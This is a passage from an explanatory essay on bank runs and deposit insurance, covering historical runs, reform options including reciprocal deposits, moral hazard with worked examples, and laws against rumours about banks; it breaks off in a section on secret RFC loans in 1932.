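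The FDIC says some large depositors with such balances still withdrew nearly everything. The homeowners had little reason to run and probably did not know which bank held their money, but the company decided whether to move it. The company may have feared being unable to make payments on time, doubted that the insurance would cover every balance, or just wanted to move all its accounts together. The withdrawal records don't establish which reason mattered most, but they show that depositors may withdraw even insured money.

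At SVB and Signature, some depositors kept leaving even after the government had promised to cover all deposits, according to Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank*. By then, both banks had failed, so customers had practical reasons to find another bank even if they believed the promise.

#### Ohio's private insurance fund

In 1985, the Ohio Deposit Guarantee Fund, a private fund without federal backing, insured deposits at about 70 Ohio thrifts (savings institutions that mainly financed home loans). That March, a Florida securities dealer called ESM collapsed after years of fraud. Home State Savings Bank in Cincinnati, one of the fund's largest members, faced heavy losses on its dealings with ESM.

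Depositors rushed to withdraw money from Home State, which soon closed. Its losses threatened to use up the fund, which had only about $130 million. Customers of the other members saw that their own insurance might now be worthless, and they began to run too. On 15 March, Governor Richard Celeste closed all the thrifts that relied on the fund. Most had to obtain federal insurance, or show that they qualified for it, before they could fully reopen.

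The runs did not spread to federally insured thrifts in the same cities. Both groups faced much the same local economy and alarming news, so Ohio is unusually good evidence that the insurer's credibility matters, although the privately insured thrifts may also have been weaker. Depositors had good reason to doubt the private fund. Diamond had warned that a private insurer would need enough reserves to survive a run on all its members, and Ohio's fund could not reliably survive the failure of a single member.

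#### A run in Gujarat

Government-backed insurance can also fail to prevent runs if it takes too long to pay. In *Understanding Bank Runs*, Iyer and Puri (2012) studied a solvent cooperative bank in Gujarat, India, whose depositors ran in 2001 after a larger cooperative bank nearby failed because of fraud. Federal insurance covered each depositor up to 100,000 rupees, but payment could take a long time after a bank failed.

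Iyer and Puri had minute-by-minute records of withdrawals, so they could see who ran and when. Uninsured depositors were more likely to run than insured ones, but some insured depositors also ran. According to Cipriani and colleagues' summary, people with balances close to the insurance limit or weak ties to the bank were also more likely to run. Depositors who had been customers for longer or had borrowed from the bank were more likely to stay.

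Depositors were also more likely to withdraw their money when people in their social network did. Those people may have passed on information about the bank, or depositors may have feared each other's withdrawals. Insurance reduced the effect of the alarm but did not eliminate it. The bank survived, but depositors who had run generally did not come back.

#### Runs in the laboratory

In real runs, insured and uninsured depositors differ in many ways besides insurance. In laboratory experiments, researchers can assign different levels of coverage to otherwise similar groups. Participants play depositors for real money, and waiting to withdraw earns them the most only if enough others wait too.

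Madies (2006), in *An Experimental Exploration of Self-Fulfilling Banking Panics*, had groups play such a game repeatedly. Panics occurred even though nothing was wrong with the bank's investments, and groups often failed to return to the better outcome in later rounds. Partial insurance did not reliably prevent panics, whereas full insurance did. This agrees with Dybvig's argument for full insurance.

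In *On the Dynamics and Severity of Bank Runs*, Schotter and Yorulmazer (2009) gave depositors several opportunities to withdraw and measured how quickly they did so. The depositors did not know exactly how well the bank's investments would do. In this setting, even limited insurance made runs less severe, because depositors waited longer before withdrawing.

The results are compatible because partial insurance can slow a run without removing the reason for it. A few extra days could be enough for a real bank to borrow money or find a buyer. However, the experiments involved small stakes and small groups, so they are more useful for testing the theory than for choosing a coverage limit. Participants also knew the insurance rules and received prompt payment, so the experiments left out the doubts about insurance that caused trouble in Ohio and Gujarat.

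### Covering more of the money

In May 2023, the FDIC set out three options for reform. Limited coverage would keep a limit for each depositor, perhaps a higher one. Unlimited coverage would insure every deposit. Targeted coverage would give much more insurance to accounts that businesses use for payments such as wages and bills, and keep a lower limit for other deposits.

The FDIC considered targeted coverage the most promising option. More than 99 percent of accounts were already below $250,000, so a modest increase in the general limit would do little for the businesses whose withdrawals had caused the trouble. A company can spread spare savings among several banks, but splitting its payroll account is much less convenient. Unlimited coverage would remove the most doubt but give large depositors less reason to avoid risky banks.

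The 2026 staff study strengthens the case for concentrating on business accounts, because many depositors who joined the runs emptied the accounts they used for daily operations. It also suggests that extra coverage might not keep the very largest customers from leaving, since some withdrew money that was already insured.

Congress has not adopted any of the three options. In 2025, Senators Bill Hagerty and Angela Alsobrooks proposed a limit of $10 million for business and other payment accounts that earn no interest, excluding those at the largest banks. The general limit was still $250,000 in September 2026. But Congress has made it easier for banks to get around the limit by sharing deposits.

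#### How reciprocal deposits work

The limit applies separately at each bank, so a company with $10 million could insure it all by opening accounts at 40 banks. A reciprocal deposit network does this for the company. The company gives its $10 million to one bank, which keeps $250,000 and uses the network to place the rest in equal pieces at 39 others. Those banks send the first bank the same amount of their own customers' money in return. (In practice, the pieces are slightly smaller, to leave room for interest.)

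The company still deals with one bank, which still has $10 million to lend. But each piece of the deposit is now within the insurance limit, so the company no longer has a financial reason to join a run. The federal government insures every piece, so a depositor who trusts ordinary deposit insurance can trust this arrangement too.

Banks could already use these networks, but the law treated reciprocal deposits above a certain amount as brokered deposits, meaning money that a bank obtains through an intermediary. A bank that is short of capital cannot accept brokered deposits without the FDIC's permission, as the FDIC explains in its 2019 rule. A bank that relied on them could therefore lose access to them when it was in trouble.

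The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, mainly a law about housing, raised the amount that banks can exclude from this category. It became law on 11 July 2026 without President Trump's signature, according to Cooley's *Key Financial Services Provisions in the ROAD to Housing Act*. The old maximum was $5 billion or 20 percent of a bank's liabilities (what it owes), whichever was less. IntraFi's *Landmark Law Raises Reciprocal Deposit Cap* gives the new formula: 50 percent of the first $1 billion of liabilities, 40 percent of the next $9 billion and 30 percent of the rest, up to $30 billion in total. For banks of different sizes, the limits work out as follows:

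| Bank's liabilities | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | $4.1 billion |
| $50 billion | $5 billion | $16.1 billion |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $30 billion |

The FDIC's rule implementing this took effect on 1 September, according to Davis Polk's *FDIC issues Interim Final Rule on reciprocal deposits*. IntraFi, which runs a large deposit network and stands to gain from the change, describes reciprocal deposits as stable. That is plausible because they are insured, but customers can still move them for other reasons.

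*Community banks notch rare victory in housing package* (Williams, 2026) reports that small banks wanted the change so that they could compete for large corporate and municipal deposits. It should help them keep customers who might otherwise move to a giant bank in a crisis. It would have helped SVB much less, because the new maximum of $30 billion is less than customers there tried to withdraw on 9 March. SVB's ten largest accounts averaged $1.33 billion. Insuring an account of that size in full would take more than 5,300 banks, about a thousand more than the country has.

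#### Custodial deposits

The same law eased the rules on custodial deposits, which a company or trustee places in a bank on behalf of other people. According to R&T Deposit Solutions, an earlier version considered by the House would have let well-capitalized banks with less than $10 billion in assets exclude some of these deposits, up to 20 percent of their liabilities, from the brokered category. Williams (2026), in *How the housing bill quietly helps out fintech, crypto*, says that financial technology companies, which often collect customers' money and hold it at a partner bank, may benefit most.

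The provision makes it easier for a small bank to depend on a few companies that each control a lot of money. It does not raise the insurance limit, although each customer may have pass-through insurance. The pass-through accounts that emptied in 2023 give some reason for concern, since one company could withdraw thousands of insured people's deposits on the same day.

In *Congress has leveled the deposit playing field for community banks*, Ludwig (2026) supports both changes but argues that they should not replace broader reform. Eugene Ludwig is a former federal bank regulator who helped found the company that became IntraFi.

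#### Private insurance again

A new group of community banks plans instead to offer private insurance on accounts above the federal limit. Wack (2026), in *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?*, reports that sceptics point to the "spotty history" of such schemes. A private fund could help when one member fails for reasons of its own, such as fraud. But in a general panic, large depositors who doubted the fund might run on every bank that relied on it, as depositors did in Ohio.

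## What the guarantee costs: riskier banks and less watchful depositors

Insuring more deposits would give fewer people a reason to run, but the newly insured depositors would also have less reason to care what their bank does with their money. This problem, known as moral hazard, affects bankers as well as depositors.

### Why owners may prefer a bad gamble

Suppose a bank has $100 to lend, $95 from insured depositors and $5 from its owners. It can make a safe loan that returns $100, or take a gamble that is equally likely to return $130 or $50. For simplicity, deposits earn no interest and the bank pays nothing for its insurance.

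| | Safe loan | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Average for the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's assets | $100 | $130 | $50 | $90 |
| Depositors receive | $95 | $95 | $95 | $95 |
| Owners receive | $5 | $35 | nothing | $17.50 |
| Insurer pays | nothing | nothing | $45 | $22.50 |

The gamble destroys $10 of value on average, but the owners expect to make $12.50 more from it than from the safe loan, because they keep all the profit if it succeeds and can lose only their $5 if it fails. The insurer expects to pay $22.50, which covers both the lost value and the owners' extra profit.

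Insured depositors have no reason to object, since they get their $95 either way. Uninsured depositors would get $95 or $50, an average of $72.50. They could demand interest for the risk, but even if they received everything the gamble returned, they would get only $90 on average. Uninsured depositors who saw what the bank was planning would therefore take their money elsewhere, and the owners would have to make the safe loan. But depositors can only respond this way if they can tell a gamble from a safe loan, which is often difficult.

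Owners of a bank that is already insolvent have even more reason to gamble. Suppose the bank has $90 in assets and owes depositors $95. If it closes, the owners get nothing and the insurer pays $5. If it stays open and takes a gamble that is equally likely to return $120 or $40, the owners expect $12.50 and the insurer expects to pay $27.50.

When a bank's assets turn out to be worth less than its deposits, the insurer pays the difference. In 1977 the economist Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist who invented the Last National Bank, showed that this promise works like a put option, a right to sell something at a fixed price. The bank's owners can in effect sell its assets to the insurer for the amount of its deposits. That right is worth more when the assets could fall further, so an insurer that charges every bank the same rate gives the biggest subsidy to the riskiest ones.

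Real bankers may turn down such gambles because they value their jobs, their reputations or the future profits of a sound bank, so how often insurance leads them to take more risk is an empirical question.

### State insurance before the FDIC

Eight American states passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917. The laws covered state-chartered banks, while national banks in the same towns could not join. Calomiris and Jaremski (2016), in *Stealing Deposits*, used this difference to measure the effects of insurance. They compared insured banks with national banks in the same states and with uninsured state banks, mostly in neighbouring states. Their data came from the accounts of almost 11,000 banks from 1900 to 1920.

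They estimate that insurance increased a bank's deposits by about 31 percent and its loans by about 25 percent. Insured banks also became less able to withstand losses, because their cash fell by 3.5 percentage points as a share of assets and their capital by 2.6 points. National banks in the same states lost deposits and increased their cash and capital.

States that were about to have a farming boom might have been more likely to adopt insurance, which would make it look as if insurance had caused the growth. Nebraska and South Dakota help test this because both passed laws in 1909, but insurance did not start until 1911 in Nebraska and 1916 in South Dakota. Deposits at state banks jumped relative to those at national banks only after the insurance started.

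Most of the growth came during the First World War, when crop prices almost doubled. Insured banks expanded most in counties that grew the crops whose prices were rising. After accounting for these differences, Calomiris and Jaremski found that the remaining effect on deposits was about 11 percent, small enough to be due to chance. Insurance seems to have done the most harm when banks had attractive gambles to take, so a few years without them are a poor test of whether insurance is safe.

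Depositors also paid less attention to risk when a bank was insured. Uninsured state banks tended to lose deposits if they had lent out more of their assets or held a lot of foreclosed property, and to gain deposits if they had more capital. These factors made almost no difference to the flow of deposits into insured banks, especially during the wartime boom.

Crop prices collapsed after 1920, and all the state insurance systems failed during the decade. Depositors lost money in all of them except the one in Texas. Stronger banks could avoid the growing bills by switching to national charters, which left weaker banks to support the funds. Roosevelt's warning that insurance would make bankers lax and depositors careless fits these schemes well.

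The state insurance systems are a less reliable guide to the FDIC because the states did not guarantee their insurance funds, supervision was weak, and most of the insured banks depended on farming. Calomiris and Jaremski cite a smaller study by Felipe Aldunate, which found that insured banks gained deposits but did not take more risk or fail more often. They think its short period and small sample explain the different result. Their larger study is stronger evidence that insurance increased risk, though its estimates for individual banks rely on only three insured states.

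### The savings and loan crisis

Federal insurance had its own expensive failure in the 1980s. A separate fund, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), insured about 4,000 savings and loan associations, or thrifts. The thrifts had lent most of their money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages, and when interest rates rose sharply, they had to pay depositors more than many of the mortgages earned.

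According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent by the end of 1982. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the FSLIC had only $6.3 billion.

The government let most of them stay open, hoping that lower interest rates would rescue them. Regulators had already cut thrifts' capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 3 percent. In 1980 Congress had raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 and given thrifts more freedom to lend to property developers. A 1982 law let them lend the full appraised value of a project. Under the new rules, someone could start a thrift with $2 million and grow it to $1.3 billion in assets within a year. The owners' stake would then be about 0.15 percent of the assets, compared with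 5 percent in the example above.

Thrifts' total assets grew by 56 percent from 1982 to 1985, more than twice as fast as banks' assets. The money came from depositors attracted by high interest rates, often through brokers who moved large sums to whichever thrift paid most. Insurance let insolvent thrifts compete for new money when they should have been closing, and well-run banks and thrifts then had to pay more for deposits too.

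The government closed 1,043 thrifts between 1986 and 1995. Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, put the total cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the thrift industry paid the rest. They leave out interest on the money the government borrowed, because adding it would count the same cost twice. Estimates that include it can be two or three times as high.

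The final bill was about six times the estimated cost of acting in 1983, but moral hazard doesn't account for the whole increase. Property prices fell sharply in several regions, Congress withdrew tax breaks that had encouraged building, and some of the thrifts that later failed were still solvent in 1983. The original losses came from rising interest rates, not from insurance. Without insurance, depositors would probably have forced many insolvent thrifts to close sooner by withdrawing their money, but they might also have run on thrifts that recovered when interest rates fell.

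### Calm years and crisis years in other countries

The American episodes could be unusually bad examples, so economists have also compared countries. *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2002) studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that banking crises were more likely in those with explicit deposit insurance. The link was stronger where the government had deregulated interest rates and where institutions were weak. Their earlier working paper reports that generous coverage and government management also made the effect worse.

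Countries that expect trouble may be more likely to adopt insurance, so a link between insurance and crises doesn't prove that insurance caused them. The panics that insurance prevented are also hard to measure. Comparing the same banks before and during a crisis can help with this second problem.

Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu (2012), in *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?*, examined 4,109 publicly traded banks in 96 countries. They compared 2004 to 2006 with the crisis years from 2007 to 2009. To avoid counting guarantees that governments introduced because of the crisis, they classified each country by the insurance it had in 2003. Their main measure of safety was a "z-score", calculated as follows:

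*z* = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets) / standard deviation of the return on assets

A high score means that profits would have to fall far below their usual range to wipe out the bank's capital. Banks in countries with deposit insurance were riskier than other banks in the calm years and safer in the crisis. Over all six years, the harm in calm years outweighed the benefit in the crisis. The version published in 2014 reports the same pattern.

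We would expect this pattern if insurance encourages risk in good times and prevents panic in bad ones. The net result doesn't settle whether insurance is worth having, because it adds up changes in banks' measured risk, while the main benefit of insurance may be avoiding a rare panic that would do far more damage than a few years of riskier lending. Anginer and colleagues also mention studies of the European Union and of American credit unions that found adopting insurance to be stabilizing.

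They found that supervision made a large difference. In countries where supervisors had strong powers, such as the power to replace a bank's managers, full insurance did not increase risk to the banking system in calm years and reduced it in the crisis. Where supervisors had weaker powers, full insurance increased risk in both periods.

#### Denmark's unlimited insurance

Denmark temporarily insured all deposits without limit during the global financial crisis. Correia and colleagues describe two studies of what followed, both based on records of individual accounts. In one, Cucic and colleagues (2024) found that deposits flowed disproportionately to weaker banks with riskier loans. These banks could then keep lending to less productive, higher-risk firms.

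Iyer and colleagues (2019) found that when Denmark brought back a limit, large, important banks benefited most, while smaller banks lost funding and cut their lending. In March 2023, many American depositors also moved their money to the biggest banks. Restoring a limit may therefore do little to make depositors look for the safest bank if they think the government will rescue the largest ones anyway.

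The Danish evidence is more direct than the comparisons between countries because it shows where deposits went when coverage changed within one country. But it comes from a crisis, when one purpose of the guarantee may have been to keep weak banks open. Some of the firms that kept their loans might have recovered, and closing many banks at once could have hurt healthy borrowers too.

### When depositors ignore true warnings

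Insurance has a second drawback even if banks take no extra risk. A forecast that a bank will fail may be true whatever depositors do, and then it is useful for someone to act on it. Insured depositors have no financial reason to, so an insolvent bank can stay open and lose more money.

A bank's published accounts often make such forecasts possible. Besides the weaknesses described earlier, Correia and colleagues found that rapid lending growth is a warning sign three to five years ahead, especially since the Second World War. An insured depositor could look up much of this information but would gain almost nothing by it.

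Insured depositors may help a failing bank replace the money it is losing. Martin, Puri and Ufier (2023) studied a failing bank and found that insurance reduces withdrawals, but also that insured deposits tend to flow into failing banks and offset withdrawals by uninsured depositors. A bank that is short of money can offer higher interest, and people whose deposits are fully covered can accept without worrying about why it is offering more.

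Modern failing banks lose only about 2 percent of their deposits just before they close, but that figure is net of new deposits. People who have noticed a bank's problems could be withdrawing large sums while insured depositors, who don't need to notice them, put new money in. A stable total is therefore weak evidence that depositors think a bank is sound.

The loss of information is less serious because uninsured depositors are not good at watching banks. Before federal insurance, many were slow to leave failing banks, and others ran on sound ones. Even Silicon Valley Bank's mostly uninsured depositors waited until the bank announced a loss on its bonds, whose prices had begun falling the year before. Uninsured depositors can severely damage a bank by withdrawing their money, but they often do so too late to stop it from taking the risk.

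With fewer runs, supervisors have to decide when an insolvent bank should close. Correia and colleagues report that most modern American bank failures result from such a decision. This can be less disruptive than a run, because supervisors can arrange for another bank to take over the deposits and can avoid a hurried sale of the assets. But they can also put off the decision, as they did with the thrifts. They have less reason than a frightened depositor to act immediately, because by waiting they may avoid blame for closing a bank that could have recovered.

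### Making owners bear more of the loss

Capital rules make owners put more of their own money at risk. Suppose the owners in the gamble example contribute *E* dollars of the $100 and insured depositors provide the rest. The owners expect *E* from the safe loan and 15 + *E*/2 from the gamble, if *E* is at most 50. They prefer the safe loan only if their stake is more than $30. Raising it from $5 to $10 would reduce the insurer's expected loss from $22.50 to $20, but the owners would still choose the gamble.

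The gamble in the example is extreme, and a smaller stake would deter many real gambles. But the calculation shows why regulators usually combine capital rules with limits on what banks can do. Capital helps even if the owners still gamble, because they lose their money before the insurer has to pay.

Capital rules are only as reliable as the accounts that regulators use to measure capital. In the 1980s, regulators encouraged healthy thrifts to take over insolvent ones by allowing generous accounting. If an insolvent thrift owed depositors $100,000 and had mortgages worth only $80,000, the buyer could record the $20,000 shortfall as an asset called goodwill, which counted toward its required capital. According to the FDIC, thrifts' goodwill grew from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when it made up two-thirds of their official capital.

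The accounts therefore hid the losses that should have led regulators to act, much as the rules for valuing bonds later did at Silicon Valley Bank.

### Watching banks on depositors' behalf

Examiners should be better than depositors at spotting a gamble because they can see the loan files, but they need the skills and authority to do it. In 1984 the average thrift examiner earned $24,775, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC, and thrifts often hired away experienced examiners. Examinations in the Federal Home Loan Bank district that included Texas fell by a third after its office moved to Dallas in 1983, just as many thrifts there were growing dangerously fast. When regulators did try to crack down, the industry and its allies in Congress resisted.

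Some earlier insurance schemes relied on bankers to monitor one another. Selgin's history for the Cato Institute describes schemes in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa before the Civil War that made member banks liable without limit for one another's debts, which gave them a strong reason to police each other and close suspect members before they became deeply insolvent. All three schemes were still solvent when a federal tax on state banknotes ended them. New York's fund, which had weak supervision and no such mutual liability, was broke by the early 1840s.

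Mutual liability worked well in these small systems, but it would be difficult to apply to more than 4,000 banks. Each bank would pay only a tiny share of another's losses, so it would have little reason to investigate the others. Unlimited liability could also let one very large failure bring down many sound banks.

### Charging risky banks more

Charging riskier banks higher premiums could remove the subsidy for gambling. If the insurer in the example charged the owners $22.50 for taking the gamble and nothing for making the safe loan, they would make $10 less on average from the gamble than from the safe loan, so they would choose the safe loan. Any extra charge above $12.50 would be enough. Charging the same premium in both cases would raise money for the insurer but not change the owners' choice.

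For almost 60 years, the FDIC charged every bank the same rate. After the thrift crisis, Congress ordered it to base premiums on risk, which it began doing in 1993. But from 1996 to 2006 most banks paid nothing, because the law barred the FDIC from charging banks it considered low-risk while its fund was above a target size. Many of the banks that got into trouble in 2008 had therefore paid little or nothing while making the loans that later went bad.

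A basic difficulty with risk-based premiums is that the insurer needs to recognize a gamble before it fails, when the bank's profits and capital may look best. A premium that rises only after losses appear takes money from a bank that is already weak and does little to discourage the original gamble. Even so, premiums based on what the insurer can observe early, such as rapid growth, should do better than a flat rate.

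On 25 June 2026, the FDIC proposed cutting premiums because its fund was in good health, as Sanneh (2026) reports in *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*. A healthy fund is a sign that premiums have covered recent losses, but the riskiest banks may still pay too little extra to discourage them from taking risks. Cutting every bank's premium by the same amount would leave banks' incentives much the same but give the FDIC less money for the next wave of failures.

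### Closing banks before the money is gone

If supervisors could close a bank as soon as its assets fell to the value of its deposits, the insurer would lose little and the owners would have no chance to gamble with an insolvent bank. In the thrift crisis, however, many insolvent institutions stayed open. At the end of 1984, 71 thrifts with $14.8 billion in assets were insolvent even under the lenient accounting rules. Two years later there were 225, with $68.1 billion in assets.

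Lack of money was one of the main reasons for the delay. Closing an insolvent thrift meant paying its depositors immediately, and the FSLIC had only $5.6 billion at the end of 1984. The Reagan administration opposed spending public money on closures and did not want to alarm people by closing many thrifts at once. An insurer with too little money therefore has a reason to wait and hope that insolvent banks will recover, and waiting makes the eventual bill larger.

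A 1991 law tried to limit this kind of delay. It requires regulators to restrict a bank's activities as its capital falls, and normally to put the bank into receivership or a similar process within 90 days of its tangible capital falling to 2 percent of assets or less. These rules did not prevent heavy losses to the insurance fund in the crisis that began in 2007. GAO concluded in 2011 that capital was often a late sign of trouble, so the rules took effect after a bank's condition had become serious. A deadline based on capital is useful when regulators are reluctant to act, but it doesn't help much while a troubled bank's accounts still show plenty of capital.

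### How high the limit should be

A coverage limit leaves large depositors with a reason to watch their bank, but also with a reason to run. In *Optimal Deposit Insurance* (2023), Eduardo Dávila and Itay Goldstein, co-author of the Goldstein–Pauzner model, work out how to weigh these effects. In a simplified version of their test, a slightly higher limit is worthwhile if

*s* × *L* > *q* × *k* × *T* + *m*

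Here *s* is how much the higher limit reduces the probability that a bank fails, and *L* is the value that a failure would destroy. On the other side, *q* is the remaining probability of failure, and *T* is the extra amount the insurer would then have to pay. Depositors gain that payment, so the test counts only *k*, the harm to the economy from raising each dollar in taxes. The last term, *m*, is the increase in the insurer's expected bill if the bank responds by taking more risk. The test counts all of *m* because the bank ignores this bill when it decides how much risk to take.

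Suppose a higher limit would reduce a bank's yearly probability of failure from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, and a failure would destroy $1 billion of value. The benefit is $1 million a year. If the insurer would have to raise an extra $500 million after a failure, and each tax dollar does 20 cents of harm, the cost is $900,000 a year, so the higher limit is barely worthwhile. But if it also led the bank to make riskier loans that added $200,000 a year to the insurer's expected bill, the cost would exceed the benefit.

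Moral hazard is therefore a reason for a lower limit, but how much lower depends on how well regulators control risk. If they could prevent the riskier loans, *m* would be zero and the higher limit would pass the test. Full coverage is best in the original Diamond–Dybvig model, where a full guarantee costs the insurer nothing.

The hardest quantity to estimate is *s*, the effect of the limit on the probability of failure. It may be tiny at one level of coverage and very large at another. In the earlier example with 100 depositors, insuring 44 patient depositors instead of 40 removed the danger of a run, so insuring the other 31 would not have prevented any more.

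## Controlling what is said about banks

A higher insurance limit costs money and can encourage risk-taking. Stopping people from spreading gloomy forecasts looks much cheaper, and American bankers asked for it long before federal insurance existed. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Summit Bank v. Rogers* (2012), published statements started or worsened several runs in the panic of 1907. The American Bankers Association responded that year with a model law against spreading false stories about banks. Such a law doesn't change what depositors stand to lose, so it can prevent a run only if they never hear the forecast or don't believe it.

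### Laws against false rumours

Congress considered a similar bill in 1907 but did not pass it. About 20 states did pass such laws, according to American Banker's *Court Strikes Down Law Designed to Prevent Bank Runs*. Four of them show how much the wording varied: Washington State's *Prohibiting Slanderous Statements About Financial Institutions* (1913), California's *Financial Code section 1327* (1917), Minnesota's *An act making it unlawful to falsely charge any banking concern* (1929), and New York's *False statements or rumors as to banking institutions* (Banking Law section 671).

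| State | What the law forbids | State of mind | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | False statements about a bank's "moral or financial condition", or affecting its solvency or standing | Wilful and malicious | Gross misdemeanour |
| California | Untrue statements or rumours that reflect badly on a bank's finances, "directly or by inference", or affect its solvency or standing | Wilful and knowing | Up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both |
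| Minnesota | False reports or rumours suggesting that a bank is insolvent or probably insolvent | Malicious | 30 days to 6 months in jail, a fine of at least $100, or both |
| New York | Nearly the same as in California | Wilful and knowing | Misdemeanour |

All four laws apply only to false statements, which makes forecasts awkward to prosecute. When someone says a bank will fail next month, the statement is not yet true or false. If the bank then closes, a prosecutor would have to show that it would have survived if the speaker had kept quiet. Economists still disagree about whether that was true of the Bank of the United States.

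The newspaper database described earlier suggests that these laws had few runs to prevent. Few of the runs it records clearly began with misinformation, and a law against malicious falsehoods would not have covered those that began with honest mistakes. Fear of prosecution may have stopped other rumours before they reached a newspaper, but prosecutors seldom used these laws. By 2012, California's law had been in force for 95 years, and the California Court of Appeal could find no reported case that interpreted it. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *California Law Criminalizing False Statements About the Financial Condition of Commercial Banks* (2012), also says that the state rarely enforced it.

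#### The Summit Bank case

Summit Bank was a small bank in Oakland, California. In 2009 its former chief credit administrator, Robert Rogers, posted anonymous complaints about it in the "Rants and Raves" section of the classified-ads website Craigslist. One post said that the FDIC and the state regulator were looking at the bank for the third time in less than a year, and urged customers to move their accounts. The bank sued for defamation and used a subpoena to find out who had written the posts.

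Rogers asked the court to strike the claim under a California law that protects people from lawsuits meant to silence them on public issues. That protection does not cover speech that is plainly illegal, so the bank argued that the posts were a crime under the 1917 law. The trial court sided with the bank, but the California Court of Appeal reversed the decision and held that the 1917 law was unconstitutional.

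The judges faulted the law partly because it could punish people who believed what they were saying. The words "willfully and knowingly" applied to spreading the statement, and prosecutors did not have to prove that the speaker knew it was false or had recklessly ignored the possibility. Someone who passes on a rumour usually doesn't know whether it is true. The judges also found the law too vague, because nobody could tell in advance when a remark would reflect badly on a bank "by inference", and too broad, because it covered legitimate opinions as well as deliberate lies. They worried most that people who could not tell what was illegal would say nothing about banks.

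The last fault matters most for self-fulfilling forecasts. The bank argued that the law was aimed at bank runs and only incidentally at speech. The judges replied that a law meant to stop listeners from reacting to what they hear restricts the content of speech. American courts allow such restrictions only if they are narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose. A self-fulfilling forecast does harm only through listeners' reactions, so any law against such forecasts would face the same test. The judges accepted that preventing runs was a legitimate aim and left open the possibility that a more careful defamation law would pass.

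The bank and the California Bankers Association also argued that courts should be especially protective of banks when many were failing. The judges thought this was when people most needed to be free to discuss which banks were sound. That is a good argument if the warnings are right, but it does little to help a solvent bank facing a false one. Summit Bank survived. In early 2012 it was still making steady profits, and its capital was almost 16 percent of its assets, adjusted for risk. Craigslist had deleted each of Rogers's posts after a week, but because of the lawsuit, the court reprinted five of them in a published opinion.

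#### True statements that start runs

Leland Chan, the bankers' association's general counsel, told American Banker that the court's reading of the law "was not incorrect". Chan said that bank runs had not been a major concern since the creation of federal insurance, but cited IndyMac, a California bank, as an exception. The bank was already heading for insolvency in 2008 when Senator Charles Schumer published a letter expressing doubts about it. Depositors withdrew $100 million within days, and the bank failed soon afterwards. Chan noted that the 1917 law would not have applied because what Schumer had written was not false.

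A law covering such a letter would have protected IndyMac's deposits for a while by hiding a real problem, but one limited to lies leaves out the warnings that depositors have most reason to act on. The law professor Eric Spitler reviews these statutes in *Yelling "Fire" in the Financial Theater* (2024) and notes that some states have repealed theirs. California and New York still have their laws, although the 2012 ruling makes California's very hard to use. Spitler doubts that governments could stop misinformation about banks on social media even if they had the political will, and recommends strengthening the banks and deposit insurance instead.

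### An arrest in Latvia

Latvian police used criminal law against gloomy talk during a banking crisis. In October 2008, depositors moved 461 million lats (about €656 million) out of the country. On 9 November, a singer at a concert in the town of Jelgava jokingly asked the audience to wait until after the show to withdraw their money from two banks, including Parex, the country's largest domestic bank. The authorities began criminal proceedings.

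Dmitrijs Smirnovs, an economics lecturer at Ventspils University, told a local newspaper that Latvia's deposit guarantee fund could not repay everyone if banks went bankrupt, according to *Lecturer detained for attempting to destabilize the lat* (Hanley, 2008). At a public discussion, he advised people to keep their money out of banks and change their lats into dollars. The Security Police detained him for two days and took his laptop.

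Smirnovs told European Radio for Belarus, in *D.Smirnov*, that between ten and twenty thousand people had read his remarks before his arrest. Afterwards, newspapers around the world quoted them, including the *Wall Street Journal*, and Belarus was the eighteenth country whose journalists had asked him for an interview. He was still under investigation and faced up to five years in prison. He may have overestimated his original audience, but few of the foreign readers would have heard of a lecturer in Ventspils without the arrest.

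The warning was partly right. By March 2009, when the Christian Science Monitor published *Latvia uses police to quash talk of economic collapse*, the government had nationalized Parex and asked the International Monetary Fund for a loan. The economy had shrunk by 10.5 percent in a year. But the lat stayed pegged to the euro until Latvia adopted the euro in 2014. A censor in November 2008 could not have known which parts of the warning would come true. We also cannot blame Smirnovs for starting the withdrawals, since they were already large the month before.

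Insurance does not remove every temptation to control speech, as his comments about the guarantee fund show. A government might want to silence people who question the fund, because distrust of an insurer can start a run, as it did in Ohio. But if Latvia's fund was too small, arresting the person who said so did not enlarge it, while a promise to cover the shortfall would have answered the criticism.

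### Why attention can matter more than tone

Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, studied tweets about American banks around the run on Silicon Valley Bank. Banks that were already discussed a lot on Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock-market value during the run than other banks. Among banks with the usual weaknesses, those discussed more also had larger withdrawals that quarter. When attention to a bank rose over four hours, its share price tended to fall afterwards, especially if the bank was vulnerable.

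Cookson and colleagues found that attention on Twitter amplified the risk of a run, particularly when many people retweeted a message, but negative tone did not. This fits Diamond's argument that a run needs a trigger that depositors believe others have seen. Someone who sees a tweet with thousands of retweets can tell that thousands of other people are thinking about the same bank, even if the tweet's wording is neutral.

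The hourly results concern share prices, so they don't directly show that tweets caused withdrawals. Important news could also have both increased attention and lowered prices. But if attention is the main problem, deleting only the gloomiest posts would leave much of that attention in place. Official denials could add to it, and they did not stop the run on Continental Illinois. Arrests can also draw attention, as Smirnovs's did.

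### Secret loans and the list of August 1932

Governments can also control information without punishing anyone, by withholding what they know. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) began lending to banks in February 1932 and kept the borrowers' names secret, because depositors might take a loan as a sign that their bank was in trouble. It used codes in its messages to banks and its own lending offices. Some of the loans caused public controversy, however, and in July Congress required the RFC to report the names of new borrowers every month.

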